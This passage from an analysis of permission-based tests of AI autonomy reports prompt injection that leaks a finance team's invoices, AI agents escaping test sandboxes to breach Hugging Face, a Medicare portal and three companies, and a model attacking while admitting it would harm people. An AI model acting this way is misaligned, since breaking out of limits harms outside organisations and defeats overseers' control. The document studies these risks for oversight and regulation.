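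Microsoft describes a more damaging case, in which a finance team's assistant answers analysts' questions about suppliers. The assistant looks up company records with the analyst's permissions and checks bank details with an outside service that the team has approved. An attacker who can alter that service gets the assistant to include a summary of unpaid invoices in its request to the service. The analyst sees a normal answer, and the assistant was allowed to take every step it took.

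Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern seen against a growing range of company agents, and names no victim. The assistant wasn't strictly read-only, because it had a connector for writing to suppliers, but the leak didn't use that connector. An assistant that could only look things up would have leaked the same invoices.

### A harmless tool with an unforeseen use

When OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in July 2026, the agents could use the network only to install software packages through one internal service, according to OpenAI (2026). The agents used that service to reach the internet. Few reviewers would have marked the permission as dangerous, since programmers install packages every day.

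Miller's crudest bound assumes that every program passes on whatever it can. The package service sat in a research environment where some machines were online, so this bound would have included the internet and revealed the risk. OpenAI in effect used a tighter bound, which assumed that the service would pass on only packages. That assumption was reasonable, but a flaw unknown even to the service's maker made it false.

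Using the crude bound everywhere would put nearly every agent in the same class as one with a web browser, because most company computers connect to something that connects to the internet. An analyst therefore has to choose between a bound that is safe but uninformative and one that depends on the software having no undiscovered flaws.

The person who read "package installation only" and concluded that the agents couldn't reach anybody outside was wrong, even if this was a break-in rather than a harmless permission. Someone defending the access measure could fairly draw that distinction when deciding who was at fault.

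### Text that moves people

A chatbot that can only exchange text would score zero on all five of the office's scales, from write access to launching other agents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, measures how persuasive such a system can be. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered its plans before collecting the data.

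In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

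| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Coaching led them to make about 54% more checkable claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

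The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims.

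People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether participants would give away money. They received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

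Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but the decline is too large for that to matter much.

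Paid volunteers discussing policy with a stranger are also in a different situation from an employee whom a chatbot asks to break a rule. The experiments didn't test whether an AI could get anyone to hand over a password or approve a bad order. The fading of persuasion over time is less reassuring in the workplace, because a buyer in the purchasing office needs to be persuaded only long enough to press "send".

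Despite these findings, permissions still matter for text output. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive system still has to reach its targets, and that logins and identity checks make this harder. Whom a system may contact is a permission, but most profiles don't record it. They also omit message length and speed, which in these experiments determined whether a system matched a champion debater or beat one.

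### Many agents, each within its limits

Suppose 10,000 offices use the same purchasing agent, and each lets it order up to £200 of goods without approval. Each agent has a 1% chance per day of misreading a rumour about a toner shortage and ordering the full amount. If the agents make this mistake independently, about 100 of them make it each day, almost never more than 130, and their orders total around £20,000. If they all run on the same model and read the same rumour, they may all make the mistake together. In that case, suppliers receive no mistaken orders on most days, but about one day in 100 they receive £2 million of them.

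The average is £20,000 a day in both cases, and every office's profile is the same. The cases differ in how closely the agents' mistakes coincide, which no single office can observe.

Stein gives reasons to expect the second pattern. Many agents run on a few underlying models, and similar training makes them act more alike than the people they replace. Agents could all withdraw money from banks at the same time, or fill emergency phone lines with calls. Stein says such structural risks are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised, so this route has the least evidence.

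The closest thing to a real case is the Hugging Face breach, which grew out of OpenAI's test. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, coordinated on goals that none could have achieved alone. The breach is good evidence that agents can do more together than alone. But these agents had already gone far outside their limits, so the breach provides little evidence about whether agents that keep to their limits can together cause a disaster.

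### Testing the measure on the incidents of 2026

Four incidents that became public in 2026 allow a rough test of whether a record of each system's permissions would have shown the danger. If the record was accurate and alarming, the measure worked and somebody accepted the risk. If the record was wrong about effective access, the audit was at fault. An incident fully supports the objection only if the record was accurate and looked benign.

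In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between the agents.

In June, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

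Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but the test systems were connected to the internet.

In August, AISI reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a single security challenge. It counted 19 such actions, which targeted real people and organisations.

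| Incident | What the record would have listed | Effective access | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Installing packages; no internet, no contact between agents | The internet and other agents | Record wrong about effective access |
| Medicare portal | Research on public websites | More of one website than its owner intended | Harm within a profile that looked benign |
| Anthropic's tests | No internet access | Live internet access | Record wrong about effective access |
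| AISI's test | Internet access, a hacking task, misuse filters off | Much as listed | Profile showed the danger |

The AISI case is the clearest example. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that internet access was a "deliberate part" of the test and that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they weren't allowed to do. Anyone reading that profile would have seen that the system had few limits and that its task rewarded hacking.

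Anthropic's case is an ordinary audit failure. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes a company statement that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the internet connection. They could have found it without any theory of indirect access, because a request from a test machine to any outside website would have succeeded. PocketOS's stray token was the same kind of failure, since the record there also listed less than the agent could reach.

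Hugging Face is a harder case. The same simple check would have failed to connect and so seemed to confirm the incorrect record, because only a system able to find the flaw could use the route.

The Medicare classification is the least certain. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says the agent first visited the site for routine access to statistics, which is a benign task. But a strict auditor would have written "can send any request to any public website" instead of "researches public statistics", which would move the case towards the last row of the table. The strict wording also fits any assistant that researches questions on the open web, so it would have given no reason to worry about this agent in particular. Ministers described the incident's impact as relatively minor.

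These incidents are mostly evidence of a problem with bad records, and only one gives the objection much support. They don't show that the other routes are rare, because the companies and AISI found them by looking for break-ins. A search of logs for unauthorised access would miss a chatbot that talked someone into a bad decision, or thousands of offices ordering toner on the same morning. The cases also aren't a sample of everyday deployments, since three of the four come from hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, and the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

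Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. These signs were visible in the models' behaviour but couldn't have been found in the record of permissions, where an auditor comparing the settings with the previous month's would have seen no change.

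### What the replies answer

One reply is to measure what a system can reach rather than what people meant to grant it. Gordon Rios of the company Magnitude said in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that the industry has spent far less time verifying what its models can reach than making them more powerful. This approach fully addresses Anthropic's case. It also helps with combinations of permissions when the analyst has written a rule linking them, as with the nightly job that ran scripts from the drafts folder. It doesn't find flaws nobody knows about. It also works poorly for affordances that depend on people, because an analyst would have to judge what a reader might do after a persuasive message, with no list of settings to consult.

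Another response is to control where data and actions can go, so that what happens inside the system matters less. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck recommends in the same article that test systems refuse outgoing connections by default and log every attempt. This works well against leaks, because private data has to leave through some exit. But OpenAI had already blocked network access with one exception, and that exception was enough to get around the block. In Microsoft's finance example, the outside service was on the approved list, so a rule about destinations would have let the invoices through. Microsoft also suggests checking the content of each outgoing request for sensitive data, which would stop the invoices if the check recognised a summary of them.

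Operators could apply similar controls to text by limiting whom a system may write to, how often, and at what length. Going by the persuasion experiments, a cap on length and speed would reduce the AI's persuasiveness to about that of a coached champion debater, who still moved opinion by nearly ten points. The cap would also make the system less useful to anyone who wanted a long answer.

The remaining reply is to treat certain combinations of permissions as high-risk, however benign each permission looks alone. Meta's rule would have flagged the finance assistant if the team had counted the outside service as a source of untrusted input. But the team had approved that service, so they could easily have counted it as trusted. And if nobody foresees a harmful use, nobody will know to list the combination of permissions that allows it.

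| Route | Measure effective access | Control where data and actions go | Treat combinations as high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless permissions together | Answers it where the analyst knows how they join | Mostly answers it, unless the exit is an approved one | Answers it for combinations on the list |
| Unforeseen use of a tool | Finds wrong settings but not unknown flaws | Contains the damage if the barrier itself holds | Leaves it open |
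| Text moving people | Leaves it open | Limits audience, length and speed; persuasion remains | Mostly leaves it open |
| Many agents within limits | Leaves it open unless someone measures the whole group | Works only with a limit that all the agents share | Leaves it open unless the rule covers the group |

The last row has no good answers because each reply is based on a single deployment. In the toner example, only the suppliers see all the orders, so they could cap the day's total. For banks and similar firms, a regulator could fill that role. Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how far critical firms depend on a few language models, and suggests they also monitor which tools those firms' agents have.

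### The same permission with a stronger model

According to Stein, the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. A permission therefore sets an upper limit on harm, and the model determines how close the agent gets to that limit.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a harmful use of some permission takes eight steps in a row, and the model completes each with probability p. One attempt succeeds with probability p⁸, and at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p⁸)ⁿ.

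| Chance of completing each step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 43% | Nearly certain |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 90% makes a single attempt about 110 times as likely to succeed, with no change to the permissions. Real steps aren't independent, and a good model that fails at one may find a way around it, so the true gap could be wider. The number of agents also matters, as the last column shows, because even the weak model succeeds about a third of the time with 100 tries.

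Chatbots have become more persuasive without gaining a new permission. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review of earlier studies that found AI systems no more persuasive than people on average. Newer chatbots have beaten champion debaters using the same permission to write messages to whoever is reading.

AISI's test is a less tidy comparison. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, says that it covered seven models under the same permissive conditions and names two, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which AISI found unsanctioned behaviour. Skill and inclination may each explain part of the difference, and a permission profile records neither. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when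 asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though less prominently.

Sometimes very little skill is needed. Anthropic says its models got into the organisations' systems with "basic techniques", which worked because of weak passwords and services that required no login. The value of internet access to an agent therefore also depends on how well the weakest system it can reach is protected. Reported rates of misbehaviour also vary widely. SC Media reports that Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The two counts cover different tasks and different kinds of misbehaviour, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that knowing an agent has internet access isn't enough to estimate the probability of harm.

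An office can deal with part of this by recording the model's name and version in the profile and doing a new audit whenever the model changes, even if the vendor changes it automatically. This step would fit into the process at ExxonMobil, where reviewers already assess capability before they set an allowed level of autonomy. The new audit would have to establish what the new model can do with the old permissions. The most direct way is to give it the same access in a sealed copy of the office's systems and tell it to get past the limits. This requires the behavioural testing that a permission check was supposed to avoid. It also requires a better seal than the one on the real systems, and the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic both began inside tests of a similar kind.

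## Permission tests in laws and regulatory proposals

A regulator has to write one rule for thousands of systems it will never see, and unlike an office running its own agent, it cannot retest each system whenever the model changes. A test that inspectors can apply from records is therefore attractive. Several official texts already mention tools, access or approval, but few impose duties that depend on them.

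### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. The definition, in Article 3, requires a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Autonomy is therefore a legal condition, but a very easy one to meet. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is independent enough if it produces an output that no person controlled or exactly specified, even if a person has to type in every input. A spam filter trained on labelled emails qualifies, and so would all three deployments of the purchasing agent. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

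The guidelines come closer to a permission test when they sort outputs, because they treat a recommendation that software applies automatically as a decision. The drafting deployment, for example, recommends orders, but the same drafts would be decisions if the office removed the buyer's approval. Both kinds of output fall within the definition, so the distinction doesn't affect whether the Act covers a system. Coverage also has little effect by itself, since the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

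The Act mentions tools in its part on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission can designate such a model as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The criteria in the European Commission's *Recital 111* include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". An annex repeats the phrase. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, it comes at the end of an item on "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", so the annex counts access to tools as part of a model's capability. A designation applies to the model, and an office that gives its agent a company card doesn't change the model's legal status. Because each customer connects different tools to the same model, it is unclear whose tools count.

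These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers can comply by following the voluntary Code. The Code's chapter on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, separates 14 capabilities from 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources". The capabilities include operating autonomously and using tools. The affordances include "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)", computing power, physical systems and the level of human oversight. Some other items on that list, such as the number of users and a lack of explainability, are not affordances in the ordinary sense.

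A developer who signs the Code must consider both lists when identifying risks. Evaluators must also test the model with tools like those it will have when in use. Developers may choose a change in affordances, among other events, as a trigger for a lighter evaluation.

The Code gives affordances less weight when a developer wants to rely on an earlier assessment. A new model can count as "similarly safe" to an old one if its benchmark scores are no higher and there are no known differences in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that would materially raise the risk. The list does not include affordances. A separate condition rules out any materially different risk scenario. This should cover a model that has gained a payment tool, but only if the developer thinks of the scenario.

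The Code also doesn't apply to most of the organizations that set agents' permissions. Its chairs drafted the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and the office that sets the purchasing agent's spending limit isn't one of them.

### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore has the official text closest to the access measure. The country's digital ministry announced the framework in January 2026 as non-binding guidance for organisations (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the media and telecoms regulator. It defines an agent's action-space as the range of actions it can take, "determined by the tools it is allowed to use and permissions on those tools". It treats autonomy separately, as depending on the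 agent's instructions and on how much people are involved, much as Stein's scheme does.

The framework divides risk into impact and likelihood. Write access and irreversible actions raise the impact of an error, while autonomy raises its likelihood. Access to external systems raises both, because the agent can send data to those systems and attackers can use them to send it instructions.

This scheme is hard to audit in one respect, because it counts an agent that follows a detailed written procedure as less autonomous than one that uses its own judgement, even if the procedure exists only in the prompt. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible. Auditors should likewise lower the autonomy rating only for procedural steps that ordinary software enforces.

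The framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its own system for handling IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
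| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnoses the fault and acts after an engineer approves |
| 10% | Live deployments, permission changes | Nothing |

A regulator who copied these tiers would have to define them more tightly. Granting an access request changes permissions, yet requests are in the top row and permission changes are in the bottom one. Dayos may mean that only routine, predefined access counts as a request. The confirmation in the top row comes from the user, who is usually the one requesting access, so it is weak evidence of independent approval. Dayos classes these actions as fully reversible, but withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already read.

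In the United States, NIST offers its two tool taxonomies as a shared vocabulary and invites others to adapt them. The taxonomies impose no duties and set no level at which a system counts as autonomous.

### Denying AI systems property and personhood

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced by Representative Thad Claggett in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the state legislature's research staff, the bill would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability. Fox News reports that they could not manage bank accounts either.

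The bill is not law. A committee held hearings on it on 21 October and 4 November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*) but had not sent it to a vote of the House as of March 2026 (Ohio General Assembly, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*). It lapses if legislators don't pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines its scope by capability, and its definition of "AI" includes any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving. The bill restricts the legal status of those systems, which is different from their access. The purchasing agent in the open-ended deployment can spend from a company card although the office owns the money, so a ban on owning property would not change what it can spend. The same is true of an agent that holds the key to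 a cryptocurrency wallet. The ban would matter more for an agent that earns money, because some person or company would have to own the proceeds.

A ban on managing bank accounts would be a real permission rule, since it would prohibit something agents now do. Its effect would depend on whether "managing" includes making a single payment at a customer's request.

The law of agency defines an agent by granted authority rather than intelligence. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard American summary, under which an agent acts with the consent and under the control of a principal and has "power to affect the principal's legal relations". They nevertheless oppose applying the rules for human agents directly to software, because it doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as people do. They would instead design software agents to avoid the harms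 that agency law tries to prevent, partly by using the interfaces that online services provide for programs. If a shop's interface has no function for changing prices, an agent can't change them through it. This approach relies on permissions without granting the agent any legal status. It works less well for an agent with a browser, which can use whatever the shop shows to human customers.

### A list of acts that people may not delegate

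Valente (2026) proposes a more direct permission rule in *The Interposition Problem*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum that represents an individual's view, not EU policy. The AI Act would name actions that no agent may carry out on its own, even if the user consents. The list would include at least irrevocable payments above a threshold the user sets, legal and contractual commitments, irreversible medical decisions, and public statements with legal or serious reputational consequences. In a reply to a reader, Valente adds starting another agent, which would need a person's approval each time. Providers would also have to disclose which actions their agent takes alone, which need approval and which it blocks. These permission tests would apply equally to weak and strong models.

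The rule is much stricter than it looks when applied to the purchasing agent. Every order is a contractual commitment, and that category has no minimum amount, so the ordering deployment could not buy a £5 box of pens without approval. A tree of 156 agents would need 155 approvals. Valente warns elsewhere in the post against constant approval requests, but this rule would produce many. The payment threshold, by contrast, can be too lax. The rule is meant to hold regardless of consent, but it lets the user choose the amount, and a user who sets it at £1 million has in practice consented to nearly everything.

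### A sample test

A general test could cover the five permissions that recur in most of these discussions:

> A deployed system is autonomous if, without a person approving the particular act, it can change records or settings in an outside system, spend money or create a debt, open an account, restart without a new instruction, or start another agent.

Any one of these is enough to meet the test. "Can" refers to effective access. Approval has to come before the act and name its target, so a standing rule such as "allow orders under £200" doesn't count as approval. The table applies the test to three systems. The chatbot answers questions and searches the web. The coding agent works in a sandbox on a disposable copy of a project, with no credentials or network access. The trading script is ten lines of code that buy £100 of an index fund every Monday with its owner's brokerage key.

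| Can it, unapproved… | Chatbot with web search | Coding agent in a sandbox | Scheduled trading script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change outside systems? | No, if it only queries a search index | No, until someone merges its work | Yes, the broker's records |
| Spend or create a debt? | Only search fees | Only computing fees | Yes |
| Open accounts? | No | No | No |
| Restart without a new instruction? | No | No, the sandbox is deleted with any schedule in it | Yes, every Monday |
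| Start agents? | No | Yes, if its harness offers sub-agents | No |
| Result | Not autonomous | Autonomous if it can start sub-agents | Autonomous |

The chatbot's result depends on details such as which web addresses it can open. If it can open any address, it can follow links that trigger an action when opened, as some unsubscribe links do. The test also needs an exemption for the system's own running costs, since otherwise any program on a metered service would count as spending money.

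A chatbot that speaks for a company may create a debt with text alone. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was liable after its customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. A chatbot that has the same tools but doesn't speak for anyone would pass the permission test.

The test does worst on the trading script, which meets three of the five conditions, more than either system with a language model, although its owner can read the code and know exactly what it will buy next Monday. A bank's standing order also meets three, because it changes the bank's records, spends money and repeats. A nightly backup to another company's server meets two. The test catches these programs because it doesn't depend on how a system chooses its actions, which also makes it easy to audit.

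How much this matters depends on what the law requires of systems that meet the definition. If it only required a permission profile, writing a one-line entry for a standing order would be a minor nuisance. If it required a licence or an outside audit, the same definition would cover much of the world's ordinary software, and regulators would probably ignore most of it.

### Adding a condition on the model

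A permission test can avoid counting standing orders and scripts by requiring that a model choose the act. The EU's definition of an AI system similarly requires the system to infer how to generate its outputs. The European Commission excludes software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons", which covers standing orders and scripts.

The guidelines also show that this boundary is hard to draw. They exclude a program that forecasts share prices by averaging past ones, and a chess program that searches ahead with a fixed method for scoring positions. But they include expert systems built from rules that specialists wrote, and they name "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something AI. Many years of use is one sign that a system falls outside. The European Commission concludes that no exhaustive list is possible and that each system needs its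 own assessment.

If the trading script buys only when the price is below its historical average, it would probably stay outside the definition. It would probably be covered if the owner replaced the average with a neural network, even though the brokerage key, the limits and the possible losses could be the same. The broker couldn't tell the two versions apart from its own records, so an auditor would need the code or the logs of calls to a model provider. A model running on the owner's computer leaves no such logs.

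A firm could also have a coding agent write the trading script, so that no model is involved when the script runs. The EU's exclusion may not cover such a script, because a natural person did not define its rules, at least not alone. But an auditor reading ten lines of code cannot tell who wrote them.

Another version doesn't use the word "model". It counts only acts whose target, amount and timing nobody fixed in advance. This excludes the Monday script, because its owner fixed all three, but still includes the ordering deployment, which chooses the amount and the timing. To apply this version, the auditor has to read the code of every simple program but doesn't have to decide what counts as AI.

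### Adding a condition on generality

A second kind of repair covers only systems that can do many kinds of task. Toner and colleagues describe agents by degrees of four properties, rather than by a single dividing line: the complexity of their goals, the complexity of their environment, how independently they plan, and whether they act directly. On this view, a program that plays the complicated strategy game StarCraft II is more agentic than a chess program, even though neither can affect anything outside its game. These degrees work well for description, but a law needs a cut-off, and the inspector would have to judge how complex a goal is.

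Generality is easier to check if the rule tests for an open-ended tool, such as a browser or a command line, because an auditor can find one in the harness's list of tools. However, the rule would then not cover the ordering deployment, which commits the office's money every weekday but has only fixed functions. Firms could also avoid the rule by replacing a browser with 200 fixed functions that do nearly everything the browser did.

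Testing the model's generality directly would close that gap, but it would bring back benchmarks and their problems with cheating and hidden ability, which permission checks avoid.

### Adding a condition on scale

A rule could instead apply only above a certain size. The AI Act already does this for general-purpose models, presuming systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the Code's chairs warn that this threshold may soon cover far more than the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. They suggest raising it, adding capability criteria, and giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption. Training computation also doesn't measure a deployment's permissions.

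Measuring scale by permissions works better. The rule might cover systems that can spend over £10,000 a month or run more than ten agents at once. An auditor can check the spending figure with the bank and the number of agents in the model provider's logs, without reading any code. But an office could divide one agent's budget among several agents that each stay below the limit, so the rule would need to count all systems under the same owner together. It would still miss thousands of small agents in different firms that make the same mistake on the same day.

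The table compares the repairs on six systems. Each column adds one condition to the sample test. The coding agent can start up to 20 sub-agents at once, and the payroll program pays 200 staff a total of £500,000 a month.

| System | Sample test | Model chooses the act | Has an open-ended tool | Over £10,000 a month or ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | No | No | No | No |
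| Coding agent in a sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading script | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payroll program | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ordering deployment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open-ended deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ordering deployment exceeds the spending threshold because its permitted orders could reach nearly £44,000 a month. The office could bring it below the threshold by adding a monthly cap, which is a sensible effect of the rule.

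The condition on the model gives the most plausible results here, but it also creates the most disputes about what counts. None of the fixes exempts the coding agent, which can start sub-agents but cannot reach anything outside its sandbox. The sample test could exempt it by counting only new agents with access beyond the sandbox. The auditor would then have to establish that agents cannot get out of the sandbox, which the list of permissions cannot show.
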